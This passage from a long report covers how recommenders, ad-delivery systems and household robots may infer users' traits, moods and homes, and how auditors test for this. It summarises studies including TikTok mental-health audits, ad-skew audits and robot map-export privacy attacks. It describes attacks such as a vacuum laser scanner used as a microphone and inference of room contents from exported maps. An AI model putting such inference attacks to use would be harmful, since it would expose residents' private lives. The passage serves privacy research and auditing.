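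None of the studies described here probes a deployed recommender for personality or mood, so they don't show whether such systems encode either. A researcher could start testing for personality without a company's help by training a recommender on the public film ratings that come with personality scores, then comparing a probe on its user embeddings with one on genre counts. Testing for mood would need a deployer's cooperation, because the mood label and the user representation have to come from the same moment. The type of recommender also matters, because a model that processes a person's latest actions at every request could track a brief change in mood, while a table of user embeddings that changes slowly hardly could.

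### User models written in words

Some companies and researchers are now designing user models that people can read. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google tested on a video platform with billions of users. The tested version groups a person's recent videos by how they look and sound, then gives a few titles from each group to a small language model, which writes a short description of each interest and suggests some new, related ones. The system stores the result, called an interest persona, in a database until it is out of date.

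The personas seem to describe interests fairly well. In a survey of thousands of American users, over 80 per cent said a label summarised a group of their videos very or extremely closely. Common mistakes were missing a main interest, giving too much weight to a few videos, keeping an old interest and repeating an interest. In a live test of more than 30 days, the personas raised watch time by a small but statistically significant 0.04 per cent.

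Google's engineers removed unsafe or sensitive videos from the example histories before training the small model. Once the system is running, a classifier checks each new persona, and if it flags one, the system reuses the user's last approved persona. The account of the running system mentions dropping videos that a user has complained about, but not sensitive ones. The language model may therefore still read titles about an illness or a divorce, with the classifier as the main safeguard against such details appearing in the persona.

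Even a harmless label can reveal a trait. One published example describes an interest in particular Bengali television series. A recommender needs this information, but it is also a strong hint about the viewer's language and background.

Google's personas cover only interests. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) goes much further, though it is a benchmark for testing personal assistants, not a product. The team, from Meta, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT, gave a language model the hashtags of posts that users had liked, watched or skipped, and had it infer "hidden personas". These include Big Five traits, the Dark Triad of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, private worries about health or money, and needs that a person may be meeting online because they go unmet elsewhere.

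Each hidden persona comes with a record of the supporting hashtags, the number of interactions, the days they span and whether they were mostly private. The pipeline drops weakly supported claims. An intense attachment to a public figure, for example, needs at least fifteen supporting interactions. The pipeline also plants decoy preferences to detect when the language model agrees too readily.

These checks make the inferences traceable but can't establish whether they are true. The 200 users are synthetic. The underlying dataset pools the histories of about ten real people with similar interests and draws new histories from the pool, so no user could take a personality questionnaire. Jiang and colleagues also invented the sensitive events in the users' lives, such as bereavements and breakups, to test whether assistants would handle them tactfully. The benchmark shows that a language model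 will readily produce a psychological profile from hashtags, but not how accurate the profile is. Assistants also had trouble using the profiles. The eight systems tested scored between 6 and 24 out of 100 on ranking posts that served a hidden motivation.

### Are readable personas easier to audit?

Text personas are easier to audit than embeddings in some ways. An auditor can search millions of personas for words such as "divorce" or "insomnia" without collecting labels or training a probe, and users can read and correct their own. An auditor can also test more easily whether the system uses a trait, by deleting the sentence that mentions it, running the recommender again and comparing the lists. Unlike an embedding, a persona is generated from written instructions, so anyone with access to them can see that the language model was asked for interests in Google's system and for personality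 in PersonaMem-v3.

But the persona may be only part of the user model. In Google's live test, the persona text narrowed the search to videos on certain topics, and a conventional model then used the person's embedding to choose among them. An auditor who checks only the persona will miss the embedding, which could still encode whatever it did before.

A text can also imply a trait without naming it, as the Bengali example does, and a filter for sensitive words will miss many such hints. Testers can address this by running attribute inference on the persona, with the same baselines they use for an embedding.

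A fluent persona is easy to believe even when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues call their written profiles auditable, and a reader can follow the reasoning from a click to an inference about the shopper, but their single sketches were no better than chance at telling people apart on personality. A tester who finds "anxious and conscientious" in a persona has learned what the system inferred about the user, but still needs to check it against a questionnaire to find out whether it is accurate.

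The most informative audit would test the personas and embeddings of the same users. If a probe can predict from the embeddings which users are sleeping badly, but a classifier can't predict this from the personas, then the readable personas leave out some of what the system has learned.

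## Auditing ad systems and video feeds from outside

Regulators, journalists and academics rarely see a company's embeddings. They can still run an outside audit, a test that needs no access to the model, by comparing what people do on a platform with what the platform shows them. They can find that a system's output depends on something about the user this way, but not how the model represents it. Finding no such dependence is only mildly reassuring, as the film recommenders of Vassøy and colleagues showed.

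### Where the evidence comes from

An auditor can set up test accounts run by scripted software. Since the auditor controls everything each account does, comparing two accounts that differ in one behaviour shows what that behaviour changes. But a test account has no age, personality or mood, only behaviour that the auditor associates with one. Test accounts can show that lingering on sad videos brings more of them, but not whether a feed would detect sadness in someone who watches football.

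Donated records come from real users, who can also fill in a questionnaire that provides the label needed to test for a trait. But the auditor can't control how these users behave. Depressed users, for example, may search for different things, follow different accounts and open the app at different hours, and any of these could explain why their feeds differ. Volunteers also tend to differ from other users.

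Some of these records are available only because the law gives people a right to a copy of their data. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users and invited all of them to request their records and donate them. Only 187 donated data, and 80 of those donations covered too few days or arrived in the wrong format, which left 107. The company also decides what the copy contains. TikTok's copy listed each video and when the person started it, but not how long they watched, so Yang and colleagues estimated viewing time from the gap before the next video. Georgia Tech has announced an audit of TikTok's recommendations, led by Munmun De Choudhury, using data from more than 10,000 adolescents.

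Ad systems allow a stronger test because an auditor can buy ads. The auditor runs two ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and compares the platform's reports of who saw each one. This method gives the auditor control over the test and reaches real people. But it shows only how the platform distributed those ads, and only for traits that the platform reports or that the auditor can infer from its reports.

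### Ad delivery under neutral targeting

An advertiser chooses an audience, and the platform's model selects who in that audience sees the ad, based partly on how likely it estimates each person is to respond. Targeting is neutral with respect to a trait when the advertiser doesn't restrict the audience by that trait, for example when it asks for all adults in a region.

Even a slight difference in those estimates can produce a very lopsided audience, because each ad slot goes to a single winner. Suppose an employer bids $10 per job application, and the model estimates the chance of an application at 0.6 per cent for a typical man and 0.5 per cent for a typical woman. Leaving aside ad quality, the ad is worth 6 cents when shown to the man and 5 cents when shown to the woman. If rival ads are usually worth 5.5 cents for both, the job ad will usually be shown only to the man. These figures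 are invented, but they show why the size of a skew is a poor guide to how sharply a model distinguishes between groups.

Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, cite a series of audits, beginning in 2019, that found ads reached skewed audiences even when the targeting was neutral. The best known is *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), in which Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job ads on Facebook and targeted them all at the same audience. In the most extreme cases, the people reached were 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for taxi company jobs. Facebook did not report race, so the researchers used voter lists, taking white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, and estimated race from the location of the people who saw each ad. They also swapped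 the regions to check that geography did not explain the results.

The researchers also ran ads whose images were almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space while software could still read the picture. Facebook delivered these with much the same skew as the visible versions. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so the skew must have come from Facebook's predictions about who would respond.

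A skew in who sees a single ad may not come from the platform's predictions. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, a job ad with a modest bid will reach mostly men, whatever the model predicts. Running two job ads together removes this problem because both face the same competition, but men and women may still differ in their qualifications for the two jobs. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann addressed this by pairing jobs that needed similar qualifications at companies whose existing staff differed in gender mix. They found a gender skew on Facebook that qualifications could not explain, but did not find one on LinkedIn.

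Later work extended the result to other kinds of ad. The same three researchers reported in 2024 that Meta showed ads for some for-profit colleges to a higher proportion of Black users than ads for comparable public colleges. For *Problematic advertising and its disparate exposure on Facebook* (2023), Ali and colleagues collected more than 32,000 ads from a panel of 132 users and found that older people and members of minority groups saw more scams, clickbait and similar material. The advertisers had set no specific targeting for 22 per cent of these ads, so the platform's delivery probably contributed to the difference.

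These audits are good evidence that delivery models predict different responses from men and women, and from Black and white users, but they don't show that the models contain anything corresponding to gender or race. A model that only counts which pages a person has clicked on would also show ads for lumber jobs mostly to men, if men had clicked on more pages about chainsaws. Platforms have removed gender from advertisers' targeting options for some kinds of ad, and have removed options for some sensitive traits, but this doesn't stop delivery models from predicting different responses.

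### What the ads reveal about the person

Chen and colleagues asked how much someone could learn about a user just from the ads that user was shown. Their data came from the Australian Ad Observatory, a research project whose volunteers had answered a demographic questionnaire and let the project record the ads they saw on Facebook between 2021 and 2023. After filtering, the researchers had 435,314 ad impressions from 891 people.

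A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first described each ad, including its tone, product category and any brands. It then used the descriptions from each browsing session to predict six of the person's traits, and summarized its reasons. Finally, it used all the summaries for a person to make an overall prediction. It received no examples of people whose traits were known.

Chen and colleagues compared these guesses with random guesses weighted by each group's share of the Australian population. That baseline is rather weak because the volunteers were not typical Australians. About 62 per cent were men, more than three quarters had a degree, and only 28 of the 891 preferred the Liberal–National coalition, one of the country's two main political forces. Their other baseline, always giving the most common answer in the population, was right about gender for only 36.5 per cent of people and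 about party for 3.1 per cent. The table therefore adds the score for always giving the most common answer among the volunteers, calculated from the published make-up of the sample.

| Trait | Draws from population shares (% right) | Commonest answer in the sample (% right) | Language model (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 49.9 | 63.5 | 74.9 |
| Age, in seven brackets | 14.9 | 20.8 | 41.2 |
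| Employment | 46.9 | 56.7 | 62.0 |
| Education | 26.6 | 42.0 | 44.9 |
| Party preference | 19.9 | 37.1 | 39.9 |
| Income, in twelve brackets | 8.3 | 16.5 | 9.1 |

The results for gender and age hold up well. The model's age guesses were off by 0.85 brackets on average, compared with 2.11 for draws from the census and 1.63 for always guessing 45 to 54. For education and party, most of the apparent success disappears against the harder baseline. Some signal remains, because the model had no information about the make-up of the sample and did not repeat one answer for everyone. But on a score that gives every party equal weight, it reached only 23.9 out of 100, against 20 for random guessing among the five options, which is far from being able to tell how someone votes.

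The model failed most clearly on income, where it picked the right bracket less often than it would have by always choosing the most common one. Its average error was 2.73 brackets, slightly better than the 3.07 from always guessing the middle of the range, so the ads may contain a rough indication of a person's income.

The successful guesses don't clearly show what Facebook's model has learned, because advertisers can select people by age and gender directly, and the language model guessed those two traits best. If a company aims a menopause supplement at women over 45, anyone who sees the ad in a woman's record can guess her gender and rough age, even if the delivery model has learned nothing about either. Chen and colleagues also found that gambling ads went more often to people in weaker economic positions, and that alcohol and political ads varied with age and gender, but advertisers'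 targeting could also explain those patterns. An auditor could reduce this uncertainty by repeating the analysis using only ads with no specific targeting, as Ali and colleagues did for problematic ads.

The language model may also have relied on stereotypes, such as assuming that fishing gear means a man. Its accuracy would still be real, since stereotypes that produced no correct guesses could not have beaten the baseline. But its errors would probably fall on people who don't fit the stereotypes, and its written reasons are not evidence of why Facebook chose an ad. Six people who looked at the ads from 100 sessions guessed gender correctly 74 per cent of the time on average, about as often as the best language models, so many of the cues must be obvious. A classifier trained on some of the volunteers' questionnaire answers and tested on the rest would better measure what the ads contain.

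All six traits are demographic or social. The study did not measure personality or mood, and its volunteers used Facebook on desktop computers, so it provides little evidence of what short videos on a phone might reveal about a user.

### An audit of TikTok's mental-health videos

In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) studied something closer to a user's state of mind. They created 30 new TikTok accounts and ran them for the first seven days of January 2026, collecting 8,727 recommended videos. Half of the accounts began by searching for phrases expressing distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half began by searching for help, with phrases such as "depression help".

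After that, software scrolled through 40 videos a day on each account. A language model used the captions, hashtags and images to classify whether each video was about mental health. On some accounts, the software played mental-health videos for 25 seconds longer than other videos. On some it did the reverse, and on some it played every video for six to eight seconds.

The accounts' viewing affected the share of mental-health videos in their feeds far more than their searches did. That share grew to about 45 per cent for accounts that lingered on these videos, whichever search they had started with, compared with 11 to 13 per cent for accounts that avoided them and 16 to 20 per cent for accounts that treated all videos alike. The search did affect which kind of mental-health videos appeared. Among accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than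 potentially harmful ones, while the reverse was true for those that had expressed distress. Every group received some potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm.

The difference between 45 and 12 per cent is too large for labelling errors to explain, but the finer results are less certain. Jamie and colleagues had a person check the language model's labels for 100 videos. On a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, the labels scored 77 out of 100 for identifying mental-health videos but only 65 for harmful ones. Each of the six combinations of search and behaviour also had only five accounts.

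Jamie and colleagues also conclude that a single search has a lasting effect, because mental-health videos never disappeared from any group's feed. But every account had made a mental-health search, so it is impossible to tell how many of these videos a new American user would get without one. Some of the remaining 11 per cent may also be mislabelled.

### Following distress without representing it

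The software that ran these accounts was not distressed, so TikTok can't have detected its distress. The feed filled with videos about depression all the same. A simple rule is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose that a feed sorts videos into groups by who watches them, and gives each group a share of tomorrow's feed equal to its share of the seconds watched today. If a group now fills a fraction *s* of the feed, and the account spends *a* seconds on each of its videos and *b* seconds on each of the others, its share tomorrow is

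*s*′ = *as* / (*as* + *b*(1 − *s*))

Accounts that lingered on mental-health videos watched them for about 32 seconds and other videos for about 7. If mental-health videos start at an invented 15 per cent of the feed, the rule weights each share by watch time and gives 4.8 / (4.8 + 5.95), or 45 per cent, after one day. The share falls to 4 per cent for an account that does the reverse and stays at 15 per cent for one that treats all videos alike. The rule is far too crude to be TikTok's, since another day of lingering would raise the share to 79 per cent, while the real feeds levelled off. But it ranks the three behaviours correctly without referring to feelings, and the arithmetic would be identical for cooking videos.

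Real feeds treat cooking in a similar way. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran test accounts that each searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results and then watched every video on that topic in their feeds. Of the next 200 videos, the cooking account got 89 about cooking, the fitness account got 76 about fitness and the betting account got 89 about sports betting. Accounts that skipped everything got 17, 3 and 3 videos on those topics. These figures are close to the 45 per cent for mental health partly by luck, because the two audits used different schedules and viewing times, but they give no reason to think that TikTok handles distress differently from any other interest.

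Jamie and colleagues suggest that expressions of distress and searches for help lead to similar feeds because they lie close together in the system's embedding space. This explanation is plausible, since the same people probably watch both kinds of video, but auditors can't check it from outside.

A probe might predict distress from a real user's embedding because distressed people probably watch more videos about depression. But a psychology student revising for an exam could have the same embedding as someone in despair. A fair test therefore compares the probe with a count of the mental-health videos each person has watched. If the probe does no better than the count, it is evidence only that the embedding captures viewing habits.

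Kaplan and colleagues developed a technique that could also be used with test accounts, which gives a new account the same viewing history as an existing one. They checked it by copying the history of a cooking account to four others. All five then received similar amounts of cooking in their recommendations, and clearly more than accounts with no history. An auditor could make several copies and have them watch the same videos for the same number of seconds, some copies in the afternoon and others at four in the morning. If the night-time copies started to receive more videos about loneliness, the feed would be responding to something beyond the topics watched.

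Kaplan and colleagues used the copies to study how far users can undo an interest. Among accounts with a history of watching cooking, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for those that kept watching it, 16 per cent for those that began to skip it, and just under 5 per cent for those that marked each cooking video "Not Interested". The effect of skipping often wore off. In all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs, accounts that started watching a topic again after skipping it for 200 videos got significantly more of it than accounts that went on skipping. The system may have kept a record of the old interest, or it may learn quickly enough to do the same for a new user. Ruling out the second explanation would require a comparison with new accounts that start watching the topic for the first time.

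### What happens with real users

Studies of real people find that feeds differ with mental health, but it is hard to tell why. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) cites an estimate that TikTok delivers over 4,000 per cent more videos promoting eating disorders to people who have such a disorder than to people who don't. The percentage can be this large even if people with eating disorders see few such videos, as long as the comparison group sees almost none. People with eating disorders may also search for these videos or linger on them, which would be enough to fill a feed under the simple rule above.

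Leung and colleagues also measured brain activity in a pilot study published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in June 2026. According to epocrates' *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026), a summary for clinicians, 60 psychology students watched one set of short videos from their own TikTok or Instagram accounts and another from new accounts with no history. While they watched, scalp electrodes recorded the balance of activity between the left and right frontal regions of the brain. Greater activity on the right indicates more negative emotional processing.

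Students with more depressive symptoms had fewer positive videos about relationships in their own feeds, and more negative and neutral ones, after the researchers accounted for sex and total screen time. Their brain activity was also more right-sided, but only while they watched their own feeds. Across all students, the two sets of videos produced similar brain activity, so personalised feeds were not more upsetting in general.

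This finding links a psychological measure to what a recommender shows, which most studies of recommenders don't do. But the study was small and covered a single point in time, so the link could have several explanations. Sad videos might lower people's mood, or people in a low mood might watch more sad videos and then be shown more of them. A recent breakup could also explain both a student's symptoms and the sad videos in their feed. None of these explanations requires the platform to estimate who is depressed.

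Yang and colleagues tested more directly whether usage data reveals a psychological trait. Their survey adapted a standard questionnaire on compulsive social media use, with questions on topics such as withdrawal and conflict. They counted people as "highly likely addicted" if they scored at least three out of five on four of its six questions or said they considered themselves addicted. Of the 1,590 people, 27 per cent met this standard, which is not a diagnosis.

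Among the 107 people who donated usable data, the group highly likely to be addicted watched for an average of 87 minutes a day, compared with 50 minutes for the least likely group, and returned to the app every four or five hours instead of every nine. The groups did not differ reliably in how long each session lasted, how often they finished videos or how often they liked and shared them. A small neural network that received viewing time, videos per session, the gaps between sessions and the number of cheerful videos watched identified only 46 per cent of the highly likely group, and a third of the people it flagged were not in it. These rates imply an overall accuracy of about 72 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for classifying everyone as not addicted.

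Even this modest result probably slightly overstates the network's performance, because Yang and colleagues chose most of its inputs after seeing which ones differed between the groups in the same 107 people. TikTok has much richer data and might do better. There may also be a limit to what anyone can infer from a log, since addiction depends on the harm a habit does, and a log doesn't record missed deadlines or arguments at home. Like the research on personality and Facebook Likes, the study concerns what someone could infer from the data, not what TikTok's recommender encodes.

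An auditor who compares someone's passing mood with the next five videos may miss a change in the feed that could appear by the following evening. For *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) watched 68 people use TikTok in ten-minute sessions and collected donated histories covering 2.65 million videos. They found that recommendations did not reflect what users had just done, though many users believe they do. The topics a person watched did change often over longer periods. In the mental-health audit, the feeds of the different groups separated by the second day.

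An auditor could best test from outside whether a feed tracks mood by asking volunteers how they feel several times a day and matching their answers to their donated viewing records. The auditor would then compare people who had recently watched the same topics for similar lengths of time, and check whether their reported mood still predicted what the feed showed them over the next day or two. If it did, the feed would be picking up something about mood from behaviour other than the choice of topic, and the auditor would have good reason to ask the company for access to the embeddings.

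## Checking what household robots learn and pass on

To move around, a household robot has to know which parts of the floor are free and how they connect. To avoid collisions, it has to know where each obstacle is and how big it is, but not what it is. To fetch something, it has to recognise the object and find a route to it. None of these tasks obviously requires facts about the residents, but the sensors used for them pick up such facts anyway.

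A map good enough for planning routes also shows a home's floor plan, and a camera that can find a mug can see the pill box next to it. *SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on robots controlled by large pre-trained models, cites research showing that the size and timing of a robot vacuum's network messages can reveal when it is cleaning, and therefore the household's routines, even if the robot encrypts everything it sends. The survey also describes LidarPhone, an attack by Sami and colleagues that turns a vacuum's laser scanner into a microphone. Sound makes nearby objects vibrate, which changes the light they reflect, so an attacker can use the raw laser readings to recover spoken digits or tell what is playing in the room.

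Health and household make-up are harder to judge. A walking frame or a second bed in use would be a strong hint, but none of the experiments described below measured how well anyone can infer either from a robot's data.

### What home robots record

Godwin (2026) warns in *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* that these machines can capture a lot of information about a home. Humanoid home robots are newer. The Norwegian-American company 1X sells NEO, which folds laundry and loads dishwashers, for $20,000. Sandoval (2026) explains in *What The Rise Of Home Humanoid Robots Means For Privacy* that a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset takes over for tricky chores and sees what the robot sees inside the house, and that the company records the session for later training. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* reports that the robot rents for about $500 a month and that 1X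 planned its first deliveries to private American customers by the end of 2026. In October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра still described a robot that was on sale but controlled by an operator, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) covers a company that hires out humanoids for €26 an hour and has a waiting list.

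1X's documents describe what its household robot NEO can sense in more detail than what data the company keeps. The product page, *NEO*, lists two cameras and four microphones. It says that the robot responds to people's gestures and expressions, and that its memory retains information to personalise the owner's experience. This memory is a user model that engineers designed. Responding to expressions also requires at least a momentary estimate of how someone looks or feels, but the page doesn't say whether NEO stores that estimate.

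1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) require buyers to consent to the company's privacy policy. The 27 October version of the *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers contact details, payments and website visits, but does not mention video, sound or maps from a robot. That version predates the planned deliveries by about a year, so the company may have written other terms for owners since.

Press coverage includes some details that the policy leaves out. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X asks people who pre-order to let human operators look into their homes to collect training data. Owners can have people blurred in the operator's view, set no-go zones and refuse a session. These controls limit what an operator sees and does, but a model trained on the recordings could still encode facts about the people in them.

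### Testing what a robot sends out

The study by Xu and Ayday is the best guide to testing what a robot passes on. They define an export as anything the robot releases from its own trusted software to something else, such as a cloud service, a log or a training pipeline. A robot may export a map without releasing any camera images. They used 120 simulated household scenes of four room types, with 80 to train the attackers, 20 to choose among them and 20 for the final test.

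As in any test for surplus information, the tester starts by defining the task and how to measure performance. For navigation, the task is to get from one point to another by a reasonably short route. The tester then builds several exports that might all be good enough. Xu and Ayday made three kinds of map, none of which named any objects. The most detailed gave the free floor space in real coordinates. Another kept the shape of the floor but rescaled it, which hid its true size and position. The least detailed was a network of connected points, with no coordinates or distances.

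Next, the tester confirms that the robot navigates equally well with each exported map. Over 1,000 trips in the test scenes, it reached its goal every time with each map, and the average quality of its routes was identical. This step makes the argument about need much simpler than it is for a recommender. If the robot navigates equally well with two maps and only one of them reveals a piece of information, the robot does not need that information to navigate.

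The last step is to attack each export. Xu and Ayday assume that the attacker sees everything the robot exports and knows the format. In their matching attack, the attacker has one map from each of the 20 test scenes and receives a damaged copy of one of them, with some features missing and noise added to the numbers. The attacker must then identify the original. Random guessing would succeed 5 per cent of the time.

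Other attacks try to infer the type of room, or whether the scene contains a privacy-sensitive object. Xu and Ayday scored these with macro-F1. For each category, precision is the share of the attacker's guesses of that category that are right, and recall is the share of its true cases that the attacker finds. The two combine as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the average of F1 over all the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Suppose that an attacker calls every scene a kitchen when a quarter of them are kitchens. Precision for kitchens is 0.25 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.4. The other three room types score zero, so macro-F1 is 0.1. A perfect attacker scores 1.

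The table shows the results for the three maps. Xu and Ayday repeated the matching attack on a second set of 120 computer-generated houses, many with several rooms, and the three maps again performed equally well.

| Map exported | Scene matched, first set (%) | Scene matched, second set (%) | Room type (macro-F1) | Sensitive object (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real coordinates | 97.0 | 100.0 | 0.736 | 0.928 |
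| Rescaled shape | 53.2 | 57.3 | 0.479 | 0.412 |
| Connections only | 78.2 | 49.7 | 0.558 | 0.567 |
| Uninformed guess | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.100 | 0.444 |

Rescaling made the maps much harder to match in both sets without making navigation worse. Reducing a map to its connections did not reliably help further. In the first set, the bare network was easier to match than the rescaled map, presumably because the pattern of connections is distinctive. In the second set, it was harder to match, although the margins of error overlapped. A tester therefore can't assume that the least detailed export is the most private, or that a ranking found in one set of homes will hold in another.

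The attack on sensitive objects shows how easily a weak attack can falsely reassure a tester. The attack scored 0.405, worse than an uninformed guess, when Xu and Ayday used only some of the information in the detailed map, and 0.928 when they used the full layout. The map shows no objects, so the attack must rely on the size and shape of the free floor. In 26 of the study's 33 pairings of attack and export, the attack had originally used only part of what the export contained.

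However, the scores for sensitive objects come from only 20 test scenes. The baseline of 0.444 implies that 16 of them had the same answer, so a score of 0.928 corresponds to one mistake. That is still much better than guessing, but a difference of one or two scenes could easily be luck.

### Shapes and targets

For collision checking, the robot exported each obstacle as a plain box with a position and a size. An attacker could often tell which object a box represented. Across 848 objects in the test scenes, recognition scored 0.704, against 0.0016 for always naming the most common object. Objects such as fridges and lamps have different proportions, and the arrangement of the other boxes gives more clues. Simulated homes may also repeat exact sizes more often than real homes do, which would make the attack look stronger than it would be in a real home.

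Xu and Ayday then rounded every position and size to one decimal place, so that a width of 0.43 became 0.4. Object recognition fell to 0.556, but the score for detecting collisions also fell, from 1.000 to 0.950. Whether the exact sizes were needed depends on how many missed or false collisions the maker will accept, and the maker of a heavy robot for a house with a toddler may accept none. Rounding did not hide the type of room, which the attacker identified perfectly from either version. The score for sensitive objects rose from 0.844 to 0.928, but by the same arithmetic as before, this is a difference of one mistake.

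The results for fetching are more encouraging. The robot can identify the requested object without outside help, then send the planning software only the information needed to reach it. Xu and Ayday compared five ways of referring to the target. The robot succeeded in 99.5 per cent of attempts with each, but the attacker's ability to recognise the target varied greatly.

| Reference to the target | Target recognised (macro-F1) |
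|---|---|
| Its name | 1.000 |
| Exact coordinates | 0.094 |
| Anonymous number | 0.094 |
| Region of the room | 0.077 |
| Point on the route network | 0.053 |
| Uninformed guess | 0.005 |

Replacing the name with a region therefore removed nearly all of the attacker's knowledge of the target without hurting task performance. This may matter more for residents than the other results, since a record of what someone asks for each day reveals more about them than the shape of their kitchen. But the change protected only the target. The export still included the layout, and the scores for room type (0.644) and sensitive objects (0.913) were the same for all five references. A robot that has to pick up the object, not just reach it, may also need to send the object's shape and orientation.

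All of this took place in simulation, with no residents and no physical robot. The matching attack used damaged copies of the same export, so it does not show how well an attacker could match two scans of a home made on different days. Xu and Ayday also examined only one export at a time. Routines, such as keeping a bedroom door shut until noon on weekdays, appear only in a series of exports, so the study doesn't measure how much a robot reveals over a month.

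A tester with access to real robots could cover much of this. The tester would recruit households, ask who lives there and what their days are like, and collect each robot's exports over several weeks. The tester would then train an attack on data from some households, use it to infer the residents' answers in others, and compare its score with that of an attack that uses only the size of the home. This would test only what leaves the robot, so to find out what a model inside it encodes, the tester would have to train probes on the model's internal activations, as researchers have done with chess models.

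### Robots that adapt to a person

In robotics, a policy is the trained model that chooses a robot's actions. Some policies adapt to the people they serve, and the model itself may then reveal information about those people. Gong and colleagues describe work by Christie and colleagues (2025), who pointed out that once someone has fine-tuned a general policy to a particular user, anyone who can run the result can infer that user's preferences by watching what the robot does, without a probe or access to the robot's data. In an invented example, a resident has taught a robot to hand things over slowly and always from the left. Someone with a copy of the policy could run it in a simulator, notice both habits, and guess that the resident has a weak right hand.

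Christie and colleagues propose a key that switches on the robot's personalised behaviour. Without it, the robot follows its general policy. The key limits who can see the user's preferences, but the model still contains them.

TidyBot (2023), which the survey also discusses, uses a language model to turn a few examples of where a person puts objects into general rules for other objects. If a resident puts two jumpers in a drawer and two coats on a hook, it might infer that knitwear goes in the drawer. Gong and colleagues count this as a privacy leak because the rules describe private household preferences. But a tidying robot needs those rules, so TidyBot is weak evidence of learning beyond the task. A rule could also reveal something it was never meant to record. For example, a rule that all medicines go on the top shelf suggests that a small child lives in the house.

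The survey's closest example of a model learning a trait it wasn't meant to learn comes from surgery. Zhan and colleagues studied a surgical model that uses an embedding for each surgeon to personalise its behaviour. According to Gong and colleagues, these embeddings carried signs of the surgeon's style and skill, which could be enough to identify the person. A home robot that kept an embedding for each resident would be an obvious place to look for the same effect.

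A robot can also reveal details of the places where it trained. Xu and Ayday cite earlier research in which attackers recovered floor plans and other properties of the training environment from a navigation policy's behavior. This could matter for home robots that keep learning while they work. 1X says that the model behind NEO improves with data the robots collect themselves, though no study described here has tested whether that model reveals anything about particular homes.

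The evidence on household robots therefore concerns homes and preferences, and much of it comes from simulation. None of the studies described here shows a deployed home robot forming an unrequested psychological model of a resident, but none tested for personality or mood, so they can't rule such models out. There is some reason to expect robots to learn simpler traits. The Overcooked agents came to encode how fast their partners worked because it helped them divide the jobs, and a robot that cooks or tidies alongside an elderly person could benefit in the same way from estimating how quickly that person moves. An estimate of walking speed is effectively a health measurement, though not a judgement about character.

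### What residents object to

Most people have never lived with a robot that talks, so research on their views relies on descriptions and pictures. For *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 Americans in spring 2024 about a social robot that could recognise faces and voices, map the home and adapt to its users. To get participants to take the robot seriously, the researchers said they were gathering feedback for a company. They did not mention privacy until the last part of the interview.

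About half the participants worried about the robot recording sound and video, including when nobody was talking to it. Only a few objected to what it might infer. One of them had looked up what Google knew about her, found it "a little bit creepy", and expected a robot to infer even more because it would collect more. About half wanted to know what a robot could collect and learn about them. Participants were more willing to accept data collection that helped personalise the robot, which suggests that many would count some user modelling as part of the robot's job.

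Participants' objections depended heavily on who would use the robot. Most had little or no concern about one bought for themselves, but most worried about one bought for a child. One mother feared that it would film her daughter changing clothes, and others disliked the idea of a robot standing in for friends. In shared homes, the main fear was that housemates would access each other's information, a risk that an audit of the maker's servers would miss. Some participants were resigned to giving up data to use any such product.

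Nineteen people are too few to give reliable percentages, and they were judging a robot they had never encountered. The larger surveys available are of younger or self-selected groups, but their results point the same way. In a readers' poll reported in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 340 of 870 people called NEO awful and a total breach of privacy, and only 48 were happy to let it train in their home. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 62 people, aged 27 on average, for *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*. Two thirds would not let a robot clearly scan everything in their private spaces, and 78 per cent were uncomfortable with it capturing clear images of private information.

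Huang and colleagues also found that people preferred a camera that takes blurry pictures to software that blurs sharp ones afterwards. For faces and identity cards, most found 32 by 32 pixels acceptable but would rather have 16 by 16 or fewer. In a second survey, of 149 people, respondents preferred lower resolutions as the robot came closer to something private, so a single fixed setting would probably not satisfy them.

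However, people's sense of what is private does not always match what attackers can do. Few interview participants worried about a robot mapping their home, and participants in the first survey tended to see depth images, which record distances instead of colours, as protecting privacy. Yet Xu and Ayday's attacker identified every type of room from a set of unlabelled boxes, using only shapes and distances.

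## Testing whether a system uses its knowledge to influence people

A recommender that encodes which users sleep badly could suggest shorter films to them, or start another episode at two in the morning. Changing the model's representation of that trait would change the output in both cases, so the kind of intervention used on the chess models isn't enough to distinguish help from exploitation. A tester also has to find out how the change in output affects people, and whether training rewards the system for that effect.

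### How training can reward changing people

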